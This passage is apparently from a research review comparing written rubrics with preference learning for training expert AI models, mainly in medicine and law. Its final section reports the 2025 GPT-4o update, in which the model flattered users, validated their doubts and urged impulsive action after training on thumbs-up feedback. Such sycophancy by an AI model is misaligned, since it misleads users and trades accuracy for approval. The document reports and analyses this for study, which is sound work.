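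### What the criteria leave out

Two people read texts that the full model had rated highly but the criteria model had not, and described what the texts had in common. They often mentioned clear writing, a twist or surprise, and novelty. These qualities are easy to list in a rubric, but novelty is hard to assess. A judge that sees one story at a time can't compare it with the community's other stories, whereas the full model was trained on thousands of them.

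Another experiment on the story votes suggests that most of the missing information can be put into words. A language model described each story in 60 words without seeing its votes, and the researchers trained a model on the descriptions instead of the stories. The trained model recovered 77% of what the criteria had missed. In a smaller test, removing all evaluative language from the descriptions made almost no difference.

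This partly supports the view that criteria were missing. The words describe the stories, but the model still had to learn the readers' standard from the votes, including, for example, that readers like a comic twist and how much that matters relative to the rest of the description. It seems people can describe most of a story's relevant features without being able to write the rule that combines them.

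The criteria may not capture all the information the judge has. When the judge that had marked the criteria was asked directly whether a paper would be highly cited, it reached an AUC of 0.835, compared with 0.724 for the criteria model. The judge may have memorized some well-known papers during training, but the result resembles Gunjal and colleagues' finding in medicine that one overall mark from a judge worked better as a reward than the sum of the points for each criterion.

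Learning a standard from choices takes a lot of data. With 6,000 stories, the full model averaged 0.714, not far above the criteria's 0.665. It reached 0.787 with 24,000 and 0.802 with nearly 77,000. On the mathematics bounties, with an eighth of the training data, the full model had no detectable advantage over the criteria after the researchers adjusted for irrelevant clues. A hospital with a few hundred preference judgements should not expect to learn much from them that its physicians couldn't have written down.

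Where there is enough data, the gap affects which text a model would pick. When the full model and the criteria model picked different papers as most likely to be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria model. For accepted answers to mathematics questions, where the gap is only 8%, it was right 1.4 times as often. A small gap can still change the choice when the candidates are close in quality.

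### Why larger groups of judges leave larger gaps

Across the 28 tasks, the gap between what the criteria predict and what the full model predicts tends to be larger when more people contribute to a decision (rank correlation 0.46). The gaps are largest for readers' votes and smallest for selections by editors or juries. In creative writing, the criteria predict which stories make an edited list of the best very short fiction as well as the full model does, but they capture only 57% of what the full model can predict about readers' votes on Reddit stories.

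Collective tacit knowledge would explain this. An editor can usually say what she is looking for, and may have to defend her choices to colleagues, but no one fills that role for a crowd. The crowd's standard comes from thousands of readers reacting to one another and to what they have read lately, and it can shift before anyone writes it down.

A gap can also appear because a crowd's total mixes groups that want different things. The 73% gap in the table comes from posts that moderators removed in four Reddit communities, which the researchers had pooled into one task. The criteria reached an AUC of 0.606 and the full model 0.889. When the researchers weighted the same criteria separately for each community, the criteria reached between 0.70 and 0.84. So most of what looked tacit was disagreement between communities about which criteria mattered. This doesn't explain every gap, since fitting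 separate models to subfields did not help in the eight other tasks where the researchers tried it.

Votes also depend on timing. The time and order in which people posted stories predicted votes better than the full model did, with an AUC of 0.829. Adjusting for timing reduced the story gap by about 30% or 60%, depending on the method. Crowds vote while editors select, so the correlation cannot show whether what matters is the number of people or how they decide.

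If the result for communities also holds in medicine, one department's standard should be easier to write down than the average preference of physicians. A rubric meant to satisfy all physicians may not predict any individual physician's choices well, even if each department could state its own priorities.

### Lawyers who scored and compared the same kind of work

No expert in any of the seven fields wrote criteria for Spangher and colleagues' study, and a specialist's rubric might capture more. In JudgmentBench, legal experts wrote a separate rubric for each task. The tasks include redrafting an indemnification clause in a client's favour and preparing questions for potential jurors. Yang and colleagues recruited 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to assess the answers.

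Education researchers have used comparative judgement as an alternative to rubric scoring for marking essays. Assessors say only which of two pieces of work is better, and a Bradley–Terry model turns many such choices into a scale. One argument for this method is that assessors find comparing easier than scoring. Another is that rubric scores are less independent than they look, because an assessor's overall impression tends to influence the mark for each criterion.

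To compare how well the two methods identify quality, Yang and colleagues needed answers whose quality they knew independently of both. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write all the answers, with each prompt setting one level ("excellent", "good" or "intermediate") for all six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience considered the resulting differences realistic. They were also subtle, since GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in only 69 of 100 pairs.

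For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, but not both.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs of answers in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The two accuracy measures look very different because the rank correlation pools all the lawyers' judgements on a task before ranking the three levels. The lawyers made about 17 judgements of each pair per task. If each judgement has a two-in-three chance of being right, the majority will usually be right. Pooling helps rubric scores much less if the criteria don't track the intended differences.

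Rubric criteria often failed to separate better answers from worse ones. When Yang and colleagues compared the marks on single criteria for answers at different levels of quality, about three quarters were ties. Two answers about chest tightness might both list the emergency signs and earn the same points, even though one explains them far better. However, experts had written the rubrics in 2024 for a different benchmark, not to measure these six qualities, so the study's design favored comparisons over rubrics.

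Length is a more serious problem. The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so a lawyer who always chose the longer answer would have scored almost perfectly. To test the effect of length, the researchers kept the excellent answers and generated new, longer versions of the weaker ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these altered pairs. They preferred the excellent answer in 43.7% of them, down from 70.3% for the same pairs before the change.

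If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for half of that 26.7-point drop, or 13.3 points. The lawyers' original preference for the excellent answer was 20.3 points above chance, so about 66% of that margin is associated with length. With length balanced, they would have preferred the excellent answer about 57% of the time, close to the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures cover different sets of pairs. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, since a longer legal analysis can cover more exceptions. Length is also easy to see, which may partly explain the lawyers' speed.

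The results do not show that lawyers were drawing on tacit knowledge. If they had been, the most senior should have gained the most from comparing, but they gained the least. Eight language models also put more pairs in the intended order by comparing than by scoring. Both findings fit the simpler explanation that comparing is easier than scoring.

JudgmentBench also measures only how well assessors recognise differences between finished answers. Nobody trained a model on either set of judgements, so the advantage might not carry over to training. A preference for length does little harm in a ranking of three answers, but a model trained on that preference can learn to write longer and longer answers. Ties may matter less in training, where the sampled answers can differ more than these three levels did.

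### Criteria in the experts' own words

The lawyers in JudgmentBench used rubrics that other people had written. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked nine experts, three language-technology researchers and six people working in the IT industry, for their own criteria. The experts first scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents, using six dimensions such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They then filled in a questionnaire about their background, how they assigned scores, and why they gave some example proposals the scores they did.

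The researchers then tried to make Llama-3.1-8B score proposals as each expert had. They used model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's weights, usually to correct a fact such as who holds an office. Given only an expert's background, the edited model exactly matched between 20% and 39% of that expert's scores. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it by 2 points for the other. On average, accuracy fell by about 3 points, and the largest fall was 13 points. Accuracy was also lower for seven experts when the researchers added the reasons for the example scores as well.

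Lin and colleagues suggest that experts' judgement is partly tacit, so stated rules do not fully capture it. Their experiment supports this only weakly. It used an editing method designed for facts, which may not have worked well on a paragraph about how someone weighs market potential. The paper does not report testing the obvious alternative of putting the criteria in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B is also a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might make better use of the same text.

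Some of the accuracy figures suggest a problem with the model rather than with the experts' criteria. The model's scores for innovativeness matched the experts' only 4% of the time on average. Random guessing would do better on any scale of up to 20 points, so the model probably scored consistently too high or too low.

The timing of the questionnaire is another difficulty, because experts who explain their scores afterwards may give reasons that sound right but did not guide them at the time. Their standards may also have changed. When the researchers had some proposals scored again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest differed by one point. The reported percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, so the sample may have been very small. If scores do change that much, no description of an expert could reproduce the original ones exactly, and the study's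 main measure counts a one-point difference as a complete miss.

Putting a few of an expert's scored proposals in the prompt raised accuracy for all nine experts, compared with a prompt that contained only the task's definitions of the dimensions. This was not a like-for-like comparison of examples and descriptions, because the definitions came from the task and not from each expert. To test more fairly whether these experts could state their standards, researchers could have them write criteria while they score, then give a current model either those criteria or the scored examples in otherwise identical prompts.

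## Given the same expert judgements, which form gives the better model?

Three studies from 2026 come close to testing this. One compiles preference pairs into a written prompt and compares the result with DPO, one trains medical reward models with and without access to the criteria, and one trains a model on infertility records in several ways. Each changes something besides the form of the experts' judgements, so none shows whether written criteria or choices alone give the better model.

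### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A hospital that wanted to know whether its cardiologists should write criteria or choose between answers would need the same cardiologists to do both, for the same set of patients' questions. Each cardiologist should do only one of the two for any given question, because writing criteria would influence a later choice.

The hospital would then train two copies of the same base model, one on each signal. It should use the same method for both, for example by turning each signal into rewards for GRPO, because the method also affects the result. *GEPA* (2025) describes a program that improves a prompt by having a model reflect on its own attempts, and reports that it reached a higher final score than GRPO, which changes the model's weights. The comparison didn't involve expert preferences, so a prompt can beat training for reasons unrelated to how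 experts expressed their preferences.

A fair comparison should allow each form the same hours of expert time, not the same number of judgements. Lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues took about two and a half times as long to score an answer with a rubric as to choose between two answers, not counting the time other lawyers had spent writing the rubrics. The comparison should also match the amount of computing. *C2* (2026), which trains reward models to use rubrics, does this by comparing them with a reward model that has no rubrics but judges each pair several times and takes the majority verdict.

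The result can also depend on the choice of test, because a test favours the model trained on the same form of judgement, whether rubrics or physicians' picks of the better answer. A test based on picks also favours any habit that the training picks happened to reward, such as writing at length. The hospital would want physicians who had no part in the training to assess the answers in both ways.

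Most earlier experiments did not compare explicit and implicit specifications based on the same expert judgements. Savage and colleagues compared SFT with DPO, neither of which used written criteria. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric rewards with a judge's own scores rather than with experts' choices.

### Twenty pairs in a prompt, a thousand in training

*Towards Spec Learning* compares a prompt compiled from 20 preference pairs with DPO on about 1,000 pairs from the same dataset. The compilation has four stages:

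1. A language model, the proposer, reads the pairs and suggests rules that would explain the choices. For the chest-tightness pair, it might suggest "urge a prompt assessment", "list emergency signs" and "keep the answer short".
2. A program groups rules with similar meanings and removes duplicates.
3. The method tests the remaining rules on other pairs, and ranks them by how often they apply and how often they point to the preferred answer. "Keep the answer short" would drop down the ranking if longer answers often won.
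4. Another language model combines the best rules into a system prompt of 150 to 300 words.

Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct then answered new questions in three conditions: as released, with the compiled prompt, and after DPO. GLM-5.1 judged the answers in pairs. Each win rate below is the share of questions on which it preferred the first condition's answer to the second's, so 0.5 is a tie.

| Dataset | Prompt against DPO | Prompt against original model | DPO against original model |
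|---|---|---|---|
| Technical questions (Stack Exchange) | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Correct code | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Avoiding false beliefs | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Mathematics | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Secure code | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Psychotherapy | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| General helpfulness | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| **Average** | **0.75** | **0.70** | **0.71** |

The prompt beat DPO on all seven datasets, although its margin on general helpfulness could have been due to chance. Adjusting for answer length did not change the winner on any dataset.

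However, the columns are hard to reconcile. The prompt and DPO did equally well on average against the original model. On Stack Exchange, DPO did slightly better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two Stack Exchange results imply that the prompt should beat DPO about 44% of the time, but the judge preferred the prompt 83% of the time. Either the answers differ in ways that a single scale of quality can't capture, or the judge is unreliable.

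### How good were the judges?

The judge's verdicts went in a circle on 13% to 25% of questions, depending on the dataset, which is direct evidence that it was unreliable. For example, it preferred the prompt to DPO, DPO to the original model, and the original model to the prompt. Choosing at random would produce a circle 25% of the time, the same rate as the judge's on the general helpfulness dataset.

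The researchers also checked two candidate judges against pairs whose preferred answer they knew:

| Dataset | Pairs | GLM-5.1 correct | GPT-5.5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20 | 70% | 50% |
| Avoiding false beliefs | 20 | 60% | 80% |
| Stack Exchange | 40 | 65% | 65% |
| General helpfulness | 40 | 75% | 75% |

They chose GLM-5.1 because GPT-5.5 was no better than chance on mathematics. They describe GLM-5.1's accuracy as clearly above chance, but it was correct on only 12 of 20 pairs (60%), and random guessing would get at least 12 right about a quarter of the time. No human judged any of the answers. On psychotherapy, GLM-5.1 gave no usable verdict on about 70% of the comparisons, possibly because it avoided the sensitive content. Each psychotherapy figure is therefore based on 31 to 37 comparisons.

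### Where the compiled prompt failed

On general helpfulness, the compiled prompt beat the original model only 55% of the time, which is consistent with chance, while DPO beat the original model 70% of the time. This dataset records choices between answers to requests of every kind. The researchers conclude that such varied preferences do not fit into a short set of rules, and that more pairs would not help. For example, one version of the prompt has six rules for all conversations, including one about giving specific food recommendations, presumably because food came up among the 20 pairs.

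*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) offers similar evidence. The developers built over 100,000 preference pairs for a small language model, covering writing, instruction following and safety. They found that preference learning helped most on tasks whose criteria are "discriminative rather than enumerable", meaning that people can tell better from worse but can't list what makes the difference. This observation comes from building one model, not from a controlled comparison.

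The size of the failure is uncertain because it depends on the judge. With the same prompt set-up and number of pairs, the compiled prompt won 58% of comparisons against DPO when GLM-5.1 was the judge, but only 29% when the judge was Gemma, which was also the judge in the preliminary experiments.

### A list or a paragraph?

In those experiments, the researchers tried five ways of selecting the 20 pairs. For each, they had the rules written both as a paragraph describing an expert and as a numbered list. With randomly selected psychotherapy pairs, the paragraph beat DPO 60% of the time and the list did so only 11% of the time, although both came from the same principles.

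This order reversed when the researchers selected the pairs whose two answers were closest in quality, with the list winning 58% of comparisons and the paragraph 20%. Averaged over all five selection methods, the paragraph won 28% of psychotherapy comparisons and the list 23%. The swing from 11% to 60% therefore looks more like instability than evidence that a clinic should write its prompts in prose. The number of pairs also had erratic effects. On the false-beliefs dataset, the win rate was 93% with 20 pairs, 27% with 30 and 75% with 40.

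The two formats also differed in content. For code, the published paragraph includes an instruction to put the arguments of library functions in the right order, which is missing from the list.

This instability weakens the main result. Averaged over the five datasets in the preliminary experiment, the prompt beat DPO in only five of the ten set-ups. The researchers used the best of the ten for their main comparison and reported the best of three proposers for each dataset, but they did not tune DPO in the same way. The choice of set-up mattered much more than the choice of proposer. Eight of the ten set-ups lost to DPO on psychotherapy, whereas all three proposers beat DPO on every dataset according to GLM-5.1.

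### What the compiled rules added

Some of the preferences began as written criteria. For the psychotherapy dataset in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), Zhang, Eack and Chen worked with experts in social work and psychiatry to write seven principles, including empathy and support for the client's autonomy. GPT-4o scored answers from various models on each principle, and they used pairs whose average scores differed by at least one point out of five for training. Two therapists then checked 200 pairs. They agreed with each other on 174, and one agreed with the dataset's labels on 184 and the other on 170.

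Compiling these pairs into a prompt therefore partly reconstructs the principles that produced them. Similarly, the dataset on correct code includes bugs that its makers inserted, so a rule such as "write code without typos" explains many of the choices. Success on such data is weak evidence that 20 pairs could convey a therapist's tacit judgement.

To test whether the rules captured the preferences, the researchers had a judge count how many rules each answer satisfied, and predicted that people would prefer the answer with the higher count. Across five datasets, these predictions were correct for 80.6% of new pairs on average, compared with 77.3% for the same judge without the rules. The rules helped most with secure code, where they raised accuracy from 45% to 67%, but they lowered it on Stack Exchange and false beliefs. For most of these datasets, then, the rules added little information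 the judge didn't already have.

The study lacks a control in which the proposer writes a prompt from the brief instruction alone, without seeing any pairs. For three of the seven datasets, the best proposer was Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model that has learned a great deal about good code apart from the pairs. The compiled prompt for code also begins with the statement that the model is an expert Python developer, which might help by itself. Without this control, it is unclear how much of the prompt's advantage came from the preferences.

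The comparison also changes the form of the signal, where it is applied and the amount of data at once. DPO had more data, which makes the prompt's results more impressive. But the results don't show whether training on the compiled rules would have worked even better, or how DPO would have done with 20 pairs.

*Auto-Rubric* (2025) compares written rules with training more directly, but only for judging answers. It reports that rubrics derived from preference data let an untrained judge match and often beat fully trained reward models.

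### One criterion at a time

In ProMedical, Geng and colleagues keep the destination fixed by putting everything into a reward model. An ordinary reward model learns one score for each answer. Theirs also reads a criterion *c* and learns how well the answer does on that criterion alone:

loss = −log σ(r(x, c, y_w) − r(x, c, y_l))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with *c* added, and *y_w* is now the answer that does better on *c*. The physician's rubric for chest tightness turns the single label "A" into four training examples. Answer A wins on urging a prompt assessment and listing emergency signs, while B wins on explaining the likely causes and acknowledging the worry. The reward model no longer has to infer why A won, and it also learns what B did well.

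The criteria fall into three groups. Proficiency, S₁, is a weighted sum of the main criteria, with weights that add up to 1. Excellence, S₂, counts bonus points for qualities such as empathy. S₃ counts safety violations. During GRPO, the reward combines them as

reward = min(S₁ + αS₂, 1 + β) − λS₃

where α sets the value of a bonus point, β sets how far bonuses can lift the reward above 1, and the penalty λ is at least 1 + β. If β is 0.2 and λ is 1.2, an otherwise perfect answer that suggests a relative's heart tablets gets a reward of 0, no more than a harmless answer that meets no criteria.

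Safety thus acts as a veto, but each violation subtracts another λ from the reward, so an answer with one violation still scores above an equally good answer with two. GRPO can therefore learn something even when all the sampled answers are unsafe, which it could not do if every unsafe answer's reward were zero.

Physicians did not choose between the answers in the training data. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rubrics for about 50,000 questions, guided by instructions and examples from experts. In each round, medical professionals corrected 500 rubrics, and their corrections became examples for the next round. In the end, 96.4% of the rubrics passed expert review. GPT-4.1 marked the answers against the criteria and agreed with experts 93.2% of the time.

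Physicians worked more directly on the test set, ProMedical-Bench. Ten licensed physicians, each with at least five years' experience, checked answers to 795 questions against the rubrics. Each case took about half an hour, and a senior physician settled disagreements.

### The same pairs, with and without criteria

In their most controlled comparison, Geng and colleagues used rubrics to relabel UltraMedical-Preference, an existing set of medical preference pairs. They trained Qwen3-8B on these labels while showing it no criteria, the whole rubric, or one criterion at a time. They repeated this with rubrics made by two other methods, Gunjal and colleagues' and InfiMed-ORBIT, and with a version of their own rubrics that drew on medical literature.

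| Shown during training | Gunjal and colleagues' method | InfiMed-ORBIT | ProMedical | ProMedical with medical literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 79.03 | 80.85 | 81.94 | 81.60 |
| Whole rubric | 80.10 | 81.07 | 82.32 | 83.20 |
| One criterion at a time | 81.32 | 81.63 | 83.60 | 84.28 |

Giving the reward model the criteria improved its score every time, and separating the criteria improved it more. For ProMedical's rubrics, the score rose from 81.94 to 83.60. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3 8B gave the same order for all four sources of rubrics. The gains are small, but their consistency makes this the best evidence in the three studies that a reward model benefits from being given the criteria behind a label.

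Part of the gain may come from the larger number of labels. Splitting each pair by criterion turns one training example into several, so the reward model had more examples to learn from, even though the questions and answers were the same.

The labels in the first row also came from rubrics, so that row doesn't test experts' bare choices. The original labels gave a score of 80.53. Relabelling with ProMedical's rubrics raised the score by 1.4 points, while relabelling with Gunjal and colleagues' method lowered it by 1.5. The quality of the rubrics therefore made about as much difference as whether the reward model saw them.

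HealthBench shows a similar pattern. After GRPO with rewards from each source, Qwen3-8B scored as follows:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench | ProMedical-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical preferences | 46.27 | 69.5 |
| Gunjal and colleagues' method | 46.27 | 71.8 |
| InfiMed-ORBIT | 47.41 | 70.2 |
| ProMedical | 53.64 | 76.39 |

On HealthBench, Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics did no better than ordinary preference labels, while ProMedical scored about 7 points higher than both. Written criteria alone do not explain that lead. ProMedical's reward model was trained on its own large dataset, so the questions and answers may have differed, not only the labels. ProMedical-Bench also favours the method, because its rubrics came from the same process as the training rubrics.

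Geng and colleagues also compare "implicit" and "explicit" training, which scored 73.15 and 76.39 overall on ProMedical-Bench. Both use rubrics, so the comparison is between two ways of using written criteria. DPO, trained on pairs labelled from the same rubrics, scored 72.05.

Some of the paper's figures need checking. In that comparison, the safety score rises from 81.50 to 90.26. But the paper also gives 90.26 as the reward model's accuracy on proficiency, and the trained model's other two scores are also identical to the reward model's. According to the abstract, GRPO improved Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy by 22.3% and its safety by 21.7%. These numbers match the gap between ProMedical's reward model and the original Qwen3-8B at ranking answers, so they do not appear to measure how much the answers improved.

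### Four methods on the same infertility records

The third study holds the source of expertise fixed. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) used 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. A model had to use a patient's history and test results to give the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, a treatment, a drug regimen to stimulate the ovaries, and the starting dose of a hormone, and to explain its reasoning. The physicians' recorded decisions served as the correct answers.

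All four versions began with OpenBioLLM-8B, an open medical model:

- SFT trained it to imitate the recorded decisions, together with explanations that ChatGPT-4o had written from physicians' examples.
- DPO continued from the SFT model, using preference pairs built from the recorded decisions and the SFT model's own answers.
- GRPO also continued from the SFT model, with a reward for matching the recorded decisions.
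- The fourth version left the SFT model's weights alone and changed its prompt. Liu and colleagues call this in-context learning, which usually means giving examples, but their prompt contained two written guidelines based on physicians' decision flowcharts.

The fourth version therefore uses explicit specification, but it is a weak test of that approach because the prompt told the model to use the guidelines only if it was unsure of its answer. Language models are poor at recognising when they are unsure, and Liu and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about prompting from this result.

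GRPO's reward added up four scores, each between 0 and 1:

reward = 0.2 × infertility type + 0.3 × drug regimen + 0.2 × dose + 0.3 × treatment

The dose earned full marks if it was within 25 units of the recorded dose and half marks if it was within 50. A plan with the right type and treatment, the wrong regimen and a dose 40 units off would score 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6. The initial diagnosis and the explanation earned no marks.

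On 821 patients left out of training, the results were:

| | SFT | Guidelines in the prompt | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type correct | 92.6% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| Treatment correct | 73.8% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| Drug regimen correct | 63.7% | 59.4% | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| Average of these three | 76.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| Diagnosis at least partly correct | 87.5% | 87.2% | 41.3% | 89.4% |
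| Average error in dose (units) | 43.9 | 48.4 | 45.1 | 44.9 |

GRPO had the highest average accuracy, but its lead over SFT was less than half a percentage point. Of the four decisions in its reward, it improved only the choice of treatment, and that improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GRPO did better than SFT on some rare kinds of genetic testing and worse on standard sperm injection, possibly because information about the male partner appeared only in free text.

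The DPO-trained model's diagnoses got much worse, and more training made the rest of its answers worse too. Its accuracy on treatment fell from 75% after one pass through the preference pairs to 12% after two. A comparison between DPO and another method can therefore depend heavily on when the developer stops training.

### What the clinicians preferred

Two specialists in reproductive medicine, both co-authors of the study, reviewed answers from only two of the models, SFT and GRPO, on 100 cases, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 for reasoning, diagnosis and feasibility of treatment, and noted any unsupported statements. Then they chose the best of three answers: SFT's, GRPO's, and the hospital's recorded plan with an explanation that ChatGPT-4o had drafted and the specialists had edited.

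They chose SFT's answer 51.2% of the time, GRPO's 26.2% and the recorded plan 22.6%. They also rated SFT slightly higher than GRPO on average, at 4.17 to 4.08 for reasoning and 4.21 to 4.09 for feasibility. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-values were 0.07 and 0.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, had reported both differences as significant, with corrected p-values of 0.048 and 0.045. The published version describes its clinical findings as exploratory.

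The two specialists also differed in how often they preferred SFT to GRPO, one in 77.5% of cases and the other in 54%. They gave the same rating 41% of the time, and their weighted kappa was 0.05, barely above chance agreement. This kappa somewhat exaggerates their disagreement, because nearly all the ratings were 4 or 5 and kappa is unreliable when ratings vary so little. Even so, much of the overall preference for SFT came from one specialist.

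Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO became more accurate but reasoned less clearly because its reward covered only the final decisions. Their data partly support this. Feasibility ratings had almost no relationship to whether the dose, treatment or regimen matched the record, so the specialists were evidently judging something the reward did not measure. But unsupported statements appeared in 18.5% of SFT's answers and 15% of GRPO's, so GRPO's explanations were not worse in every respect.

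Style could also partly explain the preference for the SFT model. It had learned to imitate ChatGPT-4o's explanations, and further training may have moved the GRPO model away from that style. But the recorded plans had the same kind of explanations and still came last, so style can't be the whole reason.

The study holds the records and the base model fixed, but it compares training methods more than forms of specification. SFT, DPO and GRPO all used the same recorded decisions, and none used written criteria for good reasoning or a feasible plan. Someone could use the same records to train one model with a rubric for those two qualities and another on the specialists' choices between answers, then have new specialists compare the two models.

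## What else does a medical model learn from people's preferences?

A model trained on the choices of the fertility specialists in Liu and colleagues' study would learn from anything that swayed them, whether sound clinical judgement or an answer's length, warmth or confident tone.

### Thousands of reasons for one label

A preference label has only two possible values, A or B. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) sorts the possible reasons behind a label into five dimensions: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. For each dimension, a language model guesses which of five features led to the choice. The style features are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency. The scheme therefore allows 5⁵ = 3,125 explanations for a single "A", and the label alone gives no reason to favour one over another.

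Accuracy can be hard to separate from qualities such as confidence, even with many labels. Suppose physicians always pick the accurate answer, and the accurate answer is also the more confident one in 90 of 100 pairs. A reward model that measures only confidence will predict 90 of the 100 choices correctly. Only the other ten pairs can show that the physicians chose for accuracy rather than confidence, and a few labelling mistakes among them could hide this. Confidence may also be easier to learn, because it shows in the wording, while recognising a wrong dose takes medical knowledge. DPO does not identify which words led the physicians to prefer an answer.

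### Do clinicians prefer the safer models?

One remedy is to have experts choose, since a physician should notice a dangerous dose however confident the wording. In *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues examined 18,685 choices that 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries made between answers from 13 models. The figures below come from their longer version, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which covers 26,804 choices.

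The clinicians compared answers without knowing which model had written them. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness (no dangerous recommendations) and accuracy. A score of −2 means that an answer is dangerous or seriously misleading, and −1 means that it could mislead or leaves out something important. Elhassan and colleagues count both as failures. They turned the choices into a Bradley–Terry score for each model, and their main table covers 12 of the 13:

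| Model | Preference score | Failed on harmlessness | Failed on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
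| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

Clinicians preferred GPT-OSS-120B most, but it also had the highest failure rate on harmlessness. Its lead over Llama 3.3 70B implies that clinicians would choose its answer about 79% of the time, although it failed on harmlessness more than twice as often. The second and third most preferred models, however, were among the safest. Across the 12 models, the correlation between preference and harmlessness failures calculated from the paper's table is about −0.06, so preference barely predicts safety. A chart in the paper gives −0.61, which does not match the table.

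These rates are hard to compare because the models did not all answer the same cases. Clinicians gave the models that can read images more of the difficult image-based cases, including electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). GPT-4o failed on 53.3% of those, so its low rank may partly reflect harder cases. The perfect accuracy of the two Llama models is also uncertain, because the wide margins of error on their average scores suggest few ratings.

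Failure rates varied far more between specialties than between models. On ECGs, 89.9% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy, mostly because the models misread the recording. The rate was 38.2% in pathology, 3.6% in reproductive health and 0.5% in endocrinology. Question length partly explains this, since questions averaged 16 words in endocrinology and 98 in intensive care. A hospital that chose a model by its overall preference score could still miss that it fails on most ECG questions.

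### What decides the choice when both answers are safe?

A fairer test compares the two answers within each choice. For 5,168 choices, the same clinician had also scored both answers. Clinicians rarely chose the answer they had rated worse, doing so in 4.0% of choices for harmlessness and 2.1% for accuracy. These figures support a milder conclusion than Elhassan and colleagues' claim that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety.

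In another 42% of choices, the two answers had the same harmlessness score, which is unsurprising because most answers are harmless. These choices still produce preference labels, so a model trained on them learns from whatever else decided each choice.

The preferred answers tended to be longer. Elhassan and colleagues measured how well different features explained the choices, using a statistic that is 0 when the features explain nothing and approaches 1 when they explain everything. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588, and all the features combined scored 0.731. They conclude that surface features slightly outweigh safety.

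That conclusion depends on what counts as a surface feature. In the chest-tightness example, completeness is a clinical matter because answer B leaves out the emergency signs. The two groups of features also overlap heavily, which shows in their separate scores adding up to far more than the combined score. Clinicians often preferred answers that were safe, complete and clear at once, and the data cannot fully separate these reasons. Whether an answer refused the request or referred the patient elsewhere explained almost none of the clinicians' preferences, so they do not seem to have penalized models for caution.

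Collecting separate safety labels would help. Elhassan and colleagues reversed a preference label whenever the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. When they recalculated the ranking, several models changed position. A developer could correct training pairs in the same way, but this would not change the tied pairs.

Safety labels are also noisy. *MeditronFO* (2026), which uses comparisons from the same platform, reports low agreement on safety, both among clinicians and between clinicians and a language model judge. Elhassan and colleagues found moderate agreement on harmlessness but less on accuracy. A hospital that wanted dependable safety labels would probably need several clinicians to score each answer.

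### The GPT-4o update

Clinicians on this platform judge answers as professionals, whereas a patient judges an answer to her own question and often hopes for a particular one. Patients and physicians can therefore disagree about which answer is better. If patients reward answers that share their view, training on their ratings can produce sycophancy, which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) define in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* as affirming what users believe whether or not it is correct.

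The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

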